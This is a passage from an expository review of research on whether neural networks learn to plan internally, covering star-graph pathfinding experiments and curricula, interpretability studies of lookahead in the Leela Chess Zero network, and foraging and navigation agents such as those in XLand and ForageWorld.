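Researchers have run experiments close to this on graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The task is to find a path from one node to another. Experimenters can set exactly how many steps ahead a network must look and remove the cues that make Sokoban scores hard to interpret. The networks are mostly transformers, the type behind language models. In most experiments, the networks must answer immediately, so any planning has to happen in their activations.

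### A star with three branches

A star graph has a central node with several branches of equal length. In this example, node 7 is the center and each of the three branches is three steps long:

- 7 → 2 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8
- 7 → 3 → 6 → 10

The network gets the nine edges in random order rather than grouped by branch (6–10, 7–5, 9–4, 1–8, 7–3, 2–9, 5–1, 7–2, 3–6), then the start, 7, and the target, 8. It has to output the first node after 7 on the path to 8, which is 5.

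A network can't work out the answer by looking only near the start. Nodes 2, 5 and 3 each have two edges and begin branches of the same length, and the nodes are numbered randomly in every graph. A network that guesses among the three will be right a third of the time.

The simplest solution is to trace back from the target, node 8. Its only edge connects it to node 1. Node 1's other edge leads to 5, and 5's other edge leads to the start, so the answer is 5. A longer branch needs more of these lookups. The network could also follow all three branches outward until one reaches 8, but it would then have to keep track of three paths at once.

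Tracing back is only a weak form of planning. It produces a sequence of future moves, but only one path leads back from the target, so the network never has to compare alternatives. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls tracing back much simpler than searching over the paths. Star graphs therefore test whether training can discover a hidden computation with several steps, which is necessary but not sufficient for planning.

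Scores on different star graphs aren't directly comparable, because guessing works better with fewer branches. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, correct for this with a skill score. For a graph with $k$ branches,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect play gives 1. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

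### The Clever Hans cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained networks to write out the whole path (7, 5, 1, 8 in the example). They used the standard method for language models, in which the network learns to predict each item in a sequence given the correct items before it. They trained on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and tested on new graphs of the same shape. The networks fit their training data, but on new graphs they found the right path about as often as if they had picked a branch at random. This happened with small transformers, a larger pretrained transformer, and Mamba, a different architecture.

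The training method made most of the path easy to predict. Once the network has been shown node 5, it can predict node 1 by looking up the edge that leads on from 5, and it can continue this way down the branch, so only the first choice requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. When they gave trained networks a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

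Once a network has learned the cheat, it can predict the later nodes without learning anything else, so only the first node still provides a useful training signal. That signal is all or nothing. Suppose tracing back takes five operations in a row, with ten possible operations at each step. Only one of the 100,000 combinations is right, and a combination with four correct operations does no better than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn from this signal grows exponentially with the number of steps.

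They then trained networks to write the path backward, starting from the target. Even networks trained from scratch could learn this, because they could find each node from the previous one with a single lookup. In another experiment, the researchers hid the correct path during training, so that the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. This was usually too hard, but it worked on some of the easier graphs, where the network learned the nodes nearest the target first.

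So intermediate supervision helps only if it comes in a useful order. The network learned the whole method when it wrote the nodes backward, but it learned almost nothing about the first choice when it wrote the same nodes forward.

Others have replicated the failure. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports it on graphs with three and five branches. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports it on graphs with only two branches of four steps each, even after training on 100 million examples.

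But Frydenlund also found that small changes made the task learnable for ordinary transformers. One was to hide or replace some of the path's nodes during training. If 5 is hidden in the example, the network can predict 1 by stepping back once from 8, and 5 by stepping back twice. Hiding nodes gives the network shorter versions of the problem to learn from. Frydenlund argues that the lack of these shorter versions caused the failure, and that a network can learn the task even if the cheat remains available. Hiding or replacing nodes still worked less well as branches became longer or more numerous.

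Changing what the network predicts can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% success on every star graph tested for networks trained to predict both the next node and their own next internal state.

### Training on many depths at once

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much better results by varying the depth of the training problems. Their graphs could have any shape without loops, and the network had to name only the next node on a path to the goal. They define lookahead as

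$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\},$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the path to the goal and $|S_i|$ are the lengths of the other paths from the start. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong path ends after two, the lookahead is two, because two steps are enough to rule out the wrong paths.

They trained the same small network on three kinds of data:

- The naive set contained random graphs. Most had a lookahead of one or two, and a lookahead above six almost never occurred.
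- The star set contained star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches.
- The balanced set contained every lookahead up to 20 equally often, with extra nodes and edges that made simple cues, such as the number of edges at a node, useless.

The network trained on the naive set did poorly even at a lookahead of five, which appeared in its training data, though rarely. The network trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs and less well on naive ones. The network trained on the balanced set was nearly perfect on all three. When Saparov and colleagues limited the balanced set to a lookahead of 12, the network could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

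They then changed the balanced network's attention weights, which control how information moves between parts of the input, to see which changes affected its answers. They concluded that the network stores, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. In the star example, one layer could record that 5 leads to 1 and that 1 leads to 8, and the next could combine these to record that 5 leads to 8. The distance covered can double with each layer, from one step to two, then four. This path-merging algorithm explained almost all of the trained network's answers that they analyzed, and they didn't find it in an untrained network.

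Path-merging is closer to planning than tracing back is, because it works out where every option leads. But the network didn't always merge the largest sets it could. Saparov and colleagues think this is why it couldn't search far beyond the depths in its training data, which had never required more efficient merging. Hard examples do matter, then, because the network learned to search only about as far as its training demanded.

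More recently, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also proved that each layer added beyond a two-layer minimum can double how far ahead a transformer looks before a move. It proved that training can find the two-layer version, but only with a specially designed curriculum and the first layer fixed in advance.

Saparov and colleagues trained networks on the balanced set from 14 random starting points at each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks bigger didn't help, and neither did letting them write out a search step by step, going down one path and backing up at dead ends. More nodes and more lookahead are different kinds of difficulty, and a training set that is well graded for one may not be for the other.

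### Training at one depth

Xu and colleagues asked whether a model could discover the strategy without training on any easier problems. They trained each copy of a model on star graphs with one depth and one number of branches. The model had to output only the first node, so it couldn't use the Clever Hans cheat on later nodes. If a model did better than chance at one depth with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on graphs one step deeper.

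| Model | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in its prompt | 7 |

The largest Qwen models have 32 billion parameters, 20,000 times as many as the small transformer's 1.6 million, but this increase in scale added only two steps. Scale did help with wider graphs. Qwen2.5-7B perfectly solved three-step graphs with ten branches, on which the small transformer failed. Depth also mattered more than the total number of nodes. GPT-4o solved 31-node graphs with ten branches of three steps but failed on 13-node graphs with two branches of six steps.

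The criterion is lenient: a model reaches a depth if it beats chance with at least one number of branches. For GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues tested on 100 graphs at a time, 26% accuracy with ten branches would count. But the trained models' skill was nearly always close to 0 or 1.

Success near the limit was also erratic. At five steps, Qwen3-32B learned graphs with four or five branches but not those with two, three or ten. GPT-4o learned all of these except the graphs with four branches. Nothing about the task makes four branches easy for one model and impossible for the other, so repeating the training might move these limits by a step.

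Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4, so they put three solved examples in its prompt and turned off its written reasoning. Its seven-step result shows what the March 2026 version could already do, after earlier training that may have included problems of many depths, so it isn't really a test of discovery. The other language models also started with some of this ability. With three examples in its prompt, GPT-4o was already well above chance on most four-step graphs, so training it on five-step graphs extended that ability by one step.

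### First a neighbor, then the strategy

The models usually learned in two stages. They first learned to name any neighbor of the start. In the example, they would answer 2, 5 or 3 and be right a third of the time. In the second stage, accuracy on new graphs either jumped to almost 100% or stayed where it was while the model memorized its training graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) had described a similar failure in networks that wrote out the whole path, whose accuracy on the first choice improved on the training graphs but stayed at chance on new ones.

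Extra branches and extra steps caused failures at different stages. With more branches, models took longer to learn the first stage, naming a neighbor, and with ten branches the small transformer never learned it. With more steps, models still learned to name a neighbor but never found the full strategy. Giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers instead of 8 didn't help it reach a depth of four.

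Naming a neighbor is a heuristic that may be a small step toward the strategy, because it requires the network to look up an edge. But learning it doesn't teach the network to use the result of one lookup in the next. The heuristic is just as accurate on deeper graphs, so a network that has learned it scores the same at depth four as at depth three, but has more to learn before its score improves.

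When the small transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the target's branch. With four or five branches, attention started at the target in the early layers and moved back toward the start in later ones. This is consistent with the model tracing the path back from the target, but Xu and colleagues did not change the attention to test this, so the evidence is weaker than that from interventions on the Sokoban agents.

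### Discovering a strategy and executing it

A model that fails at six steps might be unable to carry out a six-step strategy, or it might be able to but never discover it in training. Xu and colleagues separated these possibilities by testing trained models on depths they hadn't been trained on. Qwen3-32B, trained only on five-step graphs, stayed above chance up to eight steps, and GPT-4o got at least as far. Yet copies trained on six-step graphs did no better than guessing.

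On deeper graphs, the models often named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first one, such as 1 instead of 5 in the example. They seem to have traced back from the target and stopped too soon. Such mistakes made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors.

In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues trained models to write out each node while tracing back from the target. The language models then solved graphs of 20 steps, the deepest tested, after about 20 training updates. The small transformer also solved many of these graphs, but not those with ten branches. The strategy is therefore easy to learn when training supplies the steps. Saparov and colleagues had found that networks still struggled with larger graphs when they wrote out their search. But those networks had to explore and back out of dead ends, and the path back from a star graph's target has none.

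Xu and colleagues then removed the written steps one at a time, so the small transformer had to do more of the work internally. It eventually solved two-branch graphs of six steps without writing anything. The same network had failed at four steps when trained on answers alone, so the obstacle on these graphs was discovering the method during training. With three or more branches, it still failed at four or more steps, which may reflect a limit on what such a small network can compute.

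### Why graded training works better

Much of the difference between these studies comes from whether the training graphs ranged from easy to hard. In the balanced set, a network could learn from easy graphs to find what lies one step away. It could then solve two-step graphs by repeating that operation, and each further improvement brought more correct answers. In the fixed-depth experiments, a network training on four-step graphs got no benefit from learning to trace back one or two steps.

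However, the studies differed in other ways. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million fresh examples, while Xu and colleagues trained the small transformer repeatedly on 100,000 and GPT-4o on only 100. The network in the balanced experiment could pass information in both directions along its input, while those in the fixed-depth experiments could only pass it forward. Frydenlund found that this restriction accounts for some of the difficulty of star graphs. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data alone would remove the limit, because the failures were so abrupt, but they say they can't rule it out.

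Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) later made a more controlled comparison in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*. They trained language models to choose the next step of a proof built from invented words, without writing out any reasoning. Training started with a lookahead depth of at most 8. Whenever the model reached 98% accuracy, they raised the maximum by 8 and enlarged the vocabulary. A second copy trained on the full range of depths from the beginning.

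Up to a maximum lookahead of 128, both copies of Qwen3-0.6B learned the task, but the one trained without a curriculum needed 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation. At 256, the copy with the curriculum reached 98% accuracy, while the other stayed at about 45%. The deepest problems had two branches, so the copy without the curriculum may have been doing little more than guessing on them. Mixing in easy problems was enough for moderate depths, but for greater depths the order of the problems also mattered. The maximum lookahead also had to increase in small steps. Training stalled at 128 when the maximum rose by 64 at a time, and at 192 when it rose by 32.

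These results make the depths in *The Depth Ceiling* look like limits of fixed-depth training more than limits of transformers. Pretraining made the strategy much easier to learn but wasn't necessary. A copy of Qwen3-0.6B that started from random weights reached a lookahead of 35, though a pretrained copy got that far with about 117 times less computation.

Progress still slowed as the lookahead grew. Huang and colleagues fitted curves that level off at a lookahead of about 324 for the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B and about 120 for the copy trained from scratch. Among the Pythia models, which differ mainly in size, the estimated maximum rose from 51 to 82 to 235 as the models grew from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Scale seems to help when training gradually gets harder, although Saparov and colleagues had found no such benefit on larger graphs. These maximums are extrapolations, and the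 largest Pythia model actually reached a lookahead of 133.

The skill also carried over to some other tasks. A Qwen3-1.7B model trained with the curriculum did better than one trained without it on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks. On one test of deduction, it scored 54.9%, and the other model scored 40.6%. These figures come from one training run of each kind, so it's unclear how reliable the gains are.

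### What difficulty did on its own

In the fixed-depth experiments, Xu and colleagues increased the required lookahead without changing the rest of the task. A small network found the strategy when the task required three steps of lookahead, but memorized its training graphs when it required four. Looking ahead is the only general rule that beats guessing on star graphs, yet the network didn't learn to do it on the deeper ones. This is good evidence that making a task hard and removing shortcuts doesn't guarantee that a network will learn lookahead.

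Easy problems weren't enough either. The naive set had plenty of them, but the network trained on it failed at a lookahead of five. Easy problems helped the network find a method, which harder problems made it extend to greater depths. This fits the position that difficulty works only in combination with other factors, except that the network didn't need the beginnings of the skill before training, because it got them from easier versions of the same task.

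A graded set also contains more variety than a fixed one, which could explain why it works. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this in their experiments with written reasoning and rewards for correct answers. They kept the same number of difficulty levels, share of the hardest problems and amount of training, and changed only whether the other levels included easy problems. Including easy problems still raised accuracy on the hard ones substantially. Training only on very easy problems did not teach the model to solve the hard ones.

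### How far the results reach

Star graphs are an extreme case because they give no credit for a partly correct strategy. In most environments, an agent that looks two steps ahead does better than one that looks one step ahead, even if finding the best move requires looking five steps ahead. A Sokoban agent can earn a point by pushing one box onto a target, and its training levels vary in difficulty. Natural tasks may therefore provide much of the partial credit that Xu and colleagues deliberately removed.

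The symmetry of star graphs could bias the results in the other direction. Ordinary tasks have many useful cues that a network can learn to use instead of looking ahead. Saparov and colleagues had to design the balanced set carefully to make such cues useless, and mixing easy and hard levels of an ordinary game wouldn't do that.

The main experiments also used next-token training, in which the network sees the correct answer to every problem. In reinforcement learning, the network must produce successful attempts before training can reinforce them. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it usually lets models write out their reasoning, which would have made it hard to test planning inside the network.

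Theory suggests that training on progressively harder tasks can help under reinforcement learning too. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes an agent that explores a hidden tree, training first on trees one level deep and then on trees two levels deep. After the first stage, the agent didn't reliably back up from dead ends lower in the tree, but after the second it had learned a search that also worked on deeper trees. But this agent searches by moving around the tree, so it doesn't have to work out the route internally before it acts.

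Extra steps of computation before answering can also give a network more room for internal search. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares several such designs and finds that one appears to search forward from the starting point, a step at a time, and keeps working on longer problems than it trained on. The researchers ran the network on pairs of problems with different connections and moved its internal state from one to the other partway through. This could redirect the answer early in the computation if the connections differed near the starting point, but only later if they differed further away. Other designs showed this pattern less clearly, so extra steps alone don't guarantee that a network will learn to search.

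## When a network can look ahead, does that decide its move? The chess experiments

On star graphs, a network has almost nothing to rely on except lookahead. Chess also has many useful rules of thumb, such as keeping the king sheltered and not giving up the queen, so a network that learns to look ahead in chess will probably learn these too. Researchers have studied Leela Chess Zero, a freely available chess engine, in positions where lookahead and the rules of thumb favor different moves, and found that it sometimes follows the rules of thumb.

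### A network trained to copy a search

Leela combines a neural network with a tree search. The network's policy output gives every legal move a probability, and its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses the first to decide which moves to explore and the second to judge the positions it reaches. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

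$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions reached through that move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $P$ is the move's probability under the policy, $n$ is the number of times the search has followed it, and $N$ is the total of these counts over all moves in the position. The number $c$ controls how much the search explores.

Suppose the search has followed a quiet move 99 times, with $P = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.1$, and a queen sacrifice once, with $P = 0.05$ and $Q = 0$. If $c = 2$, the quiet move scores 0.28 and the sacrifice 0.5, so the search tries the sacrifice again. If it then finds a forced checkmate, the sacrifice's average value rises toward 1 and the sacrifice receives most of the later visits.

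Leela trains on games it plays against itself, using this search to choose the moves for both sides. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that training then adjusts the policy to match the share of visits the search gave each move.

Unlike the Sokoban agents, the policy therefore learns to copy the output of a search. Its lookahead is weak evidence about whether harder training environments lead to planning, because a separate search had already found a good answer for every training position. But the visit counts cover only the next move, so they don't directly train the network on the later steps of a plan. The network could have learned to predict the counts with heuristics alone.

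### Evidence of lookahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead when it plays without search. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved, that a much weaker network found difficult, and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict.

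In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that ruined the knight move but barely affected the weaker network's output. They then used a method called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original board but replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

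h4 is the destination of the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 across the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the altered square or the first move's destination also had a large effect, as expected. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

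Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head (a component that moves information between squares) that often carries information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. When they set the one number controlling this transfer to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing that number had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together.

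Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers took the square where the third move ends and blocked information from leaving it through the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that Leela uses these heads to compute what the piece could do next. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

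This is strong evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose its current one. But the experiments used positions chosen because they were likely to require lookahead. In 83% of them, the opponent replied on the square the player had just moved to, often by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The tests also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't show whether Leela compares alternatives.

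### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the seventh move (four moves by the player and three by the opponent). Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network.

The strength of the lookahead depended heavily on the position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the player then moved elsewhere. It also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head was more active in other lines. The first head seemed to respond to the same pattern of captures whether it came early or late in a line, so Leela may reuse one mechanism at several depths, as the Sokoban network does when it extends a path.

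Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela rated about equally. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. We'd expect this if Leela evaluates a first move partly by what the move makes possible later.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network processes its candidate moves largely separately. The 100 internal features that most influenced the probability of the network's top move overlapped by only 7% on average with the 100 that most influenced the probability of its second choice. A network that scored each move with separate heuristics could show the same pattern, so Cruz's patching results are better evidence that Leela compares possible futures. Even so, Cruz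 says those results can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Correct moves that disappear

Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela failed. Sandmann and colleagues studied many of these failures by reading out the move that the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In some, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move was the top choice after an earlier layer but not in the final output. Filters based on those of Jenner and colleagues left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

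The network's lookahead seemed intact in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square and cutting the connection back to the first had effects similar to those in solved puzzles, though somewhat smaller. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

However, an earlier layer could also favor the correct move by luck, for example because it favors captures and the correct move happens to be one. Sandmann and colleagues therefore cut the head's connection from the third move's square and read out the network's choice just before its last layer. They did this in 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had detected lookahead and the correct move still ranked first at that point. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all of the head's other connections instead. Some of the forgotten solutions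 therefore required lookahead. The true share may be higher, because the information can also travel through other heads.

### A mate in two

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probability of three of Black's moves after several of the network's layers, which the researchers number from 0 to 14:

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
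|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captures on f1 (forces mate) | 46% | 60% | 88% | 31% | 6% |
| Queen captures on h2 (loses) | 24% | 23% | 3% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 (loses) | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2% | 37% |

The early preference for the winning capture on f1 probably doesn't come from lookahead, since the same layers also favor the losing capture on h2. Both captures give check, and moves like that are often good. At layer 12, the winning capture rises to 88% and the losing one almost disappears. The last two layers then reverse this choice, and the network retreats its queen into a lost position.

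Some of the lookahead still affects the output. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the connection from the third move's square to the first move's, the probability of the winning move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Once the winning capture has been played, the network's value output also puts Black's chance of winning at 99.8%, compared with less than 1% after any other legal move.

### Steering against caution

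In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of those with forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the larger filtered set, the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one 68.3% of the time. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a preference for safe play that overrode its lookahead.

To measure this preference, the researchers used formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which score features such as king safety and threats. The network's later layers increasingly favored moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats. The researchers then changed the activations in layer 13 to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the filtered forgotten puzzles. In the general set, it solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed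 and failed 129 that it had solved. Random changes to the activations helped much less.

This shows that caution kept the network from choosing the correct move in most forgotten puzzles, but not that the network had found every one of those moves by planning. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so making any player bolder should help it solve them. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles it had not solved at any layer.

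Lin and colleagues found a similar override with a different method. In one position, their network assigned a probability of 28.8% to a checkmate in one move and 35.8% to a more cautious pawn capture. They traced the preference for the capture to features related to defense. When they switched off a feature that detected one of the player's own pawns, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. This is only one position, but it makes the override less likely to be a quirk of one network. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks.

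So a heuristic can decide a network's move even after lookahead has found a better one. This supports part of the case that training strengthens heuristics, because the network learned to look ahead but also learned a cautious rule strong enough to override lookahead.

### Is the override a reasonable price?

The override may be a side effect of a rule that usually helps. In most chess positions, giving up the queen loses the game, so a rule against sacrifices can help a network that makes mistakes when it looks ahead. Puzzles are unusual because people select them for having one clearly winning move, often a surprising one. The last layer, where much of the override happens, also makes the network play much better overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped after different layers, the version without the last layer had a rating of 1670 and the full network 2268. With a gap that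 large, the stronger player should score about 97% of the points. But the last layer does more than add caution, so we can't tell from these ratings how much the caution helps.

However, training on these positions would have taught the network to sacrifice rather than be cautious. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the network's choice before the last layer was closer to the search's result than its final output was. The researchers think that the positions probably never occurred in training, and that the network applied a rule that works well elsewhere.

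These findings are consistent, because a preference for safety can improve the network's average play and still be a mistake in a few thousand unusual positions. Those mistakes do little harm to the complete engine because its search can correct them, but a network that plays without search has no such correction. Given enough search, Leela recovers the forgotten solutions, although it needs more search than it would if it used the policy from before the last layer.

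How the override relates to difficulty is less clear. The experiments compare layers of finished networks, not stages of training, so they don't show whether caution grew stronger as the network learned to look ahead. The experiments also didn't vary the training positions. Training on more positions where only a sacrifice wins should make the cautious rule less reliable, so that the network does better by relying on its lookahead. Training against stronger opponents in ordinary games would also be harder, but it could make the cautious move the right one even more often.

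## Do richer worlds produce planning? Foraging and navigation

In star graphs, Sokoban and chess, the network sees the whole problem at once. An animal looking for food sees only what is nearby, has to remember the rest, and may find that things have changed when it comes back. Researchers have trained agents in worlds like this, and some report that the agents plan. A large, varied and partly hidden world makes memorized routes useless, but it also lets the agent try things and see what happens instead of planning.

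### Trial and error in XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 different games in XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere, or to put one object near another while keeping an opponent out of sight. The agents received a first-person view and their goal as inputs, but not their reward. The final agents earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve.

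In one test, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting the black and yellow cubes near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them for most of a minute, then stopped when it happened on the right layout. Stooke and colleagues suggest that such experimentation is a general heuristic that the agent uses when it doesn't know what to do.

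In another test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading to it. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up. The agent failed on tasks that required several ramps, so this ramp was probably a lucky accident that it recognized and used, even though the behavior looks like tool use.

Trying actions in the world isn't planning as defined here, because the agent doesn't predict their consequences before it acts. Trial and error worked well in XLand because mistakes usually only wasted time, and none of the training worlds contained a place the agent couldn't get out of. When Stooke and colleagues put a chasm between the agent and its goal, the agent fell in and stayed there. By contrast, the networks that learned to plan in Sokoban couldn't undo a bad push. The two experiments differ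 in too many other ways to show that irreversible mistakes made the difference, but an agent that can always try again has less to gain from planning.

XLand's agents also needed a separate process that kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. Removing this process cut the agents' score on their weaker tasks by about 65%. Early in training, agents without this process or an extra reward for exploring learned nothing useful.

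The successor project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), added rules for how objects change, some of them hidden from the agent. The agent could attempt the same task several times and keep its memory between attempts. This made experimenting even more valuable, because what the agent learned in one attempt could help in the next. The agent might use that knowledge to plan, or just repeat what worked.

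### Foraging agents that seem to plan

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained in a world called ForageWorld, without a world model or a search procedure, show planning-like behavior.

ForageWorld is a 96-by-96 grid with a new layout in every episode. The agent starts in the center and sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. It eats cows, which appear at fixed places and wander off, and drinks from lakes. It also has to sleep, and predators chase it when they see it. At each step it earns 0.5 points if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. If the agent eats every cow in a patch, the patch stays empty for a while, so the agent has to find other patches and come back later.

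The agents used a 512-unit recurrent network trained with PPO for three billion steps. In a new arena, a trained agent first walked in widening loops around its starting point, much like an ant searching for its nest. Later it returned to food patches by fairly direct routes. An agent without memory got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also examined 7,978 choices about which patch to revisit. The agents strongly preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows. They also avoided patches where they had met predators, though less strongly. This shows that the agents used memory to weigh several things at once. But they could have made the same choices by scoring each remembered patch and heading for the best one, without predicting what would happen on the way.

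The main evidence for planning comes from the network's activity. The researchers trained probes on it to predict how far and in which direction the agent would move over a given number of steps. The probes predicted this better than a baseline of the agent's average movement up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, and could also recover the agent's past positions over the same range.

A network that encodes only the agent's current position could pass this test. An agent 40 squares east of the center is close to the eastern edge, so it will probably be farther west in 100 steps, whether or not it has a plan, and it was probably farther west 100 steps ago. Such guesses would be even more accurate because the agents tend to return to the start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no interventions like those in the Sokoban studies, which could have shown whether the agents used this information.

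### What the extra objective taught

The agents also received intermediate supervision. Besides maximizing reward, the network had to output its position relative to its starting point, and training corrected this output using the true position. This doesn't teach the agent where to go next, but keeping track of position is part of planning a route.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained other agents without this objective, with three results:

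- The probes' predictions of past and future positions fell to chance.
- The agents moved around in much the same way as before.
- Their performance dropped in large arenas but not in small ones.

The evidence for planning in the network's activity depended on the extra objective. Even in a world this rich, reward alone didn't produce position information that the probes could read, though the agents still explored and revisited without it. The agents may have stored their position or plans in a form that these simple probes couldn't detect. But the results don't support the paper's statement that the planning-like behavior emerged "purely through emergent dynamics", at least if that behavior includes the predictions of future positions.

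The third result fits the view that difficulty works only in combination with other factors. Tracking position helped only when the arena was large, and a large arena wasn't enough to make the network learn to track its position in a readable form. The experiments didn't test whether arena size also changed how far ahead the probes could predict, which would have been a more direct test of what difficulty does.

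### Leaving a patch at the right time

A foraging animal also has to decide when to leave a patch that is running out. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), compares agents with and without a learned world model on this decision. The agent moves between two patches, and its reward on the $n$th step in a patch is $30e^{-0.01n}$. If the patches are $x$ steps apart, its average reward per step is

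$$E(n) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 30e^{-0.01i}}{x+n}.$$

The best time to leave a patch is when its reward falls to the best average the agent can achieve, counting travel time. Ecologists call this the marginal value theorem. With patches three steps apart, the agent should leave after 24 steps, when the reward has dropped to about 23.6. With patches nine steps apart, it should stay for 40 steps, until the reward is about 20.1.

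DreamerV2, the agent with a world model, left each patch at close to the best time for all four distances tested between patches, though it tended to stay slightly too long. The PPO agent, which had no world model, stayed much too long and wandered between patches. It stayed longest when the patches were closest together, which is when it should have left soonest. A third agent, also without a world model, failed to learn the task.

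Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, more than reward maximization alone, produced the efficient behavior. But leaving at the best time doesn't require planning. The patch darkened as its reward fell, so an agent could follow the heuristic of leaving at a certain darkness, with a different threshold for each distance.

DreamerV2 also does most of its anticipating during training. It learns to predict what it will see and what reward it will get, then practices on imagined sequences of 15 steps. When it acts, its policy chooses the next move directly. This is background planning, which the definition used here excludes. The 50-step "dreams" generated from the trained agent reproduced the darkening of the patches, so the agent had a world model, but they don't show that it consulted such dreams before moving.

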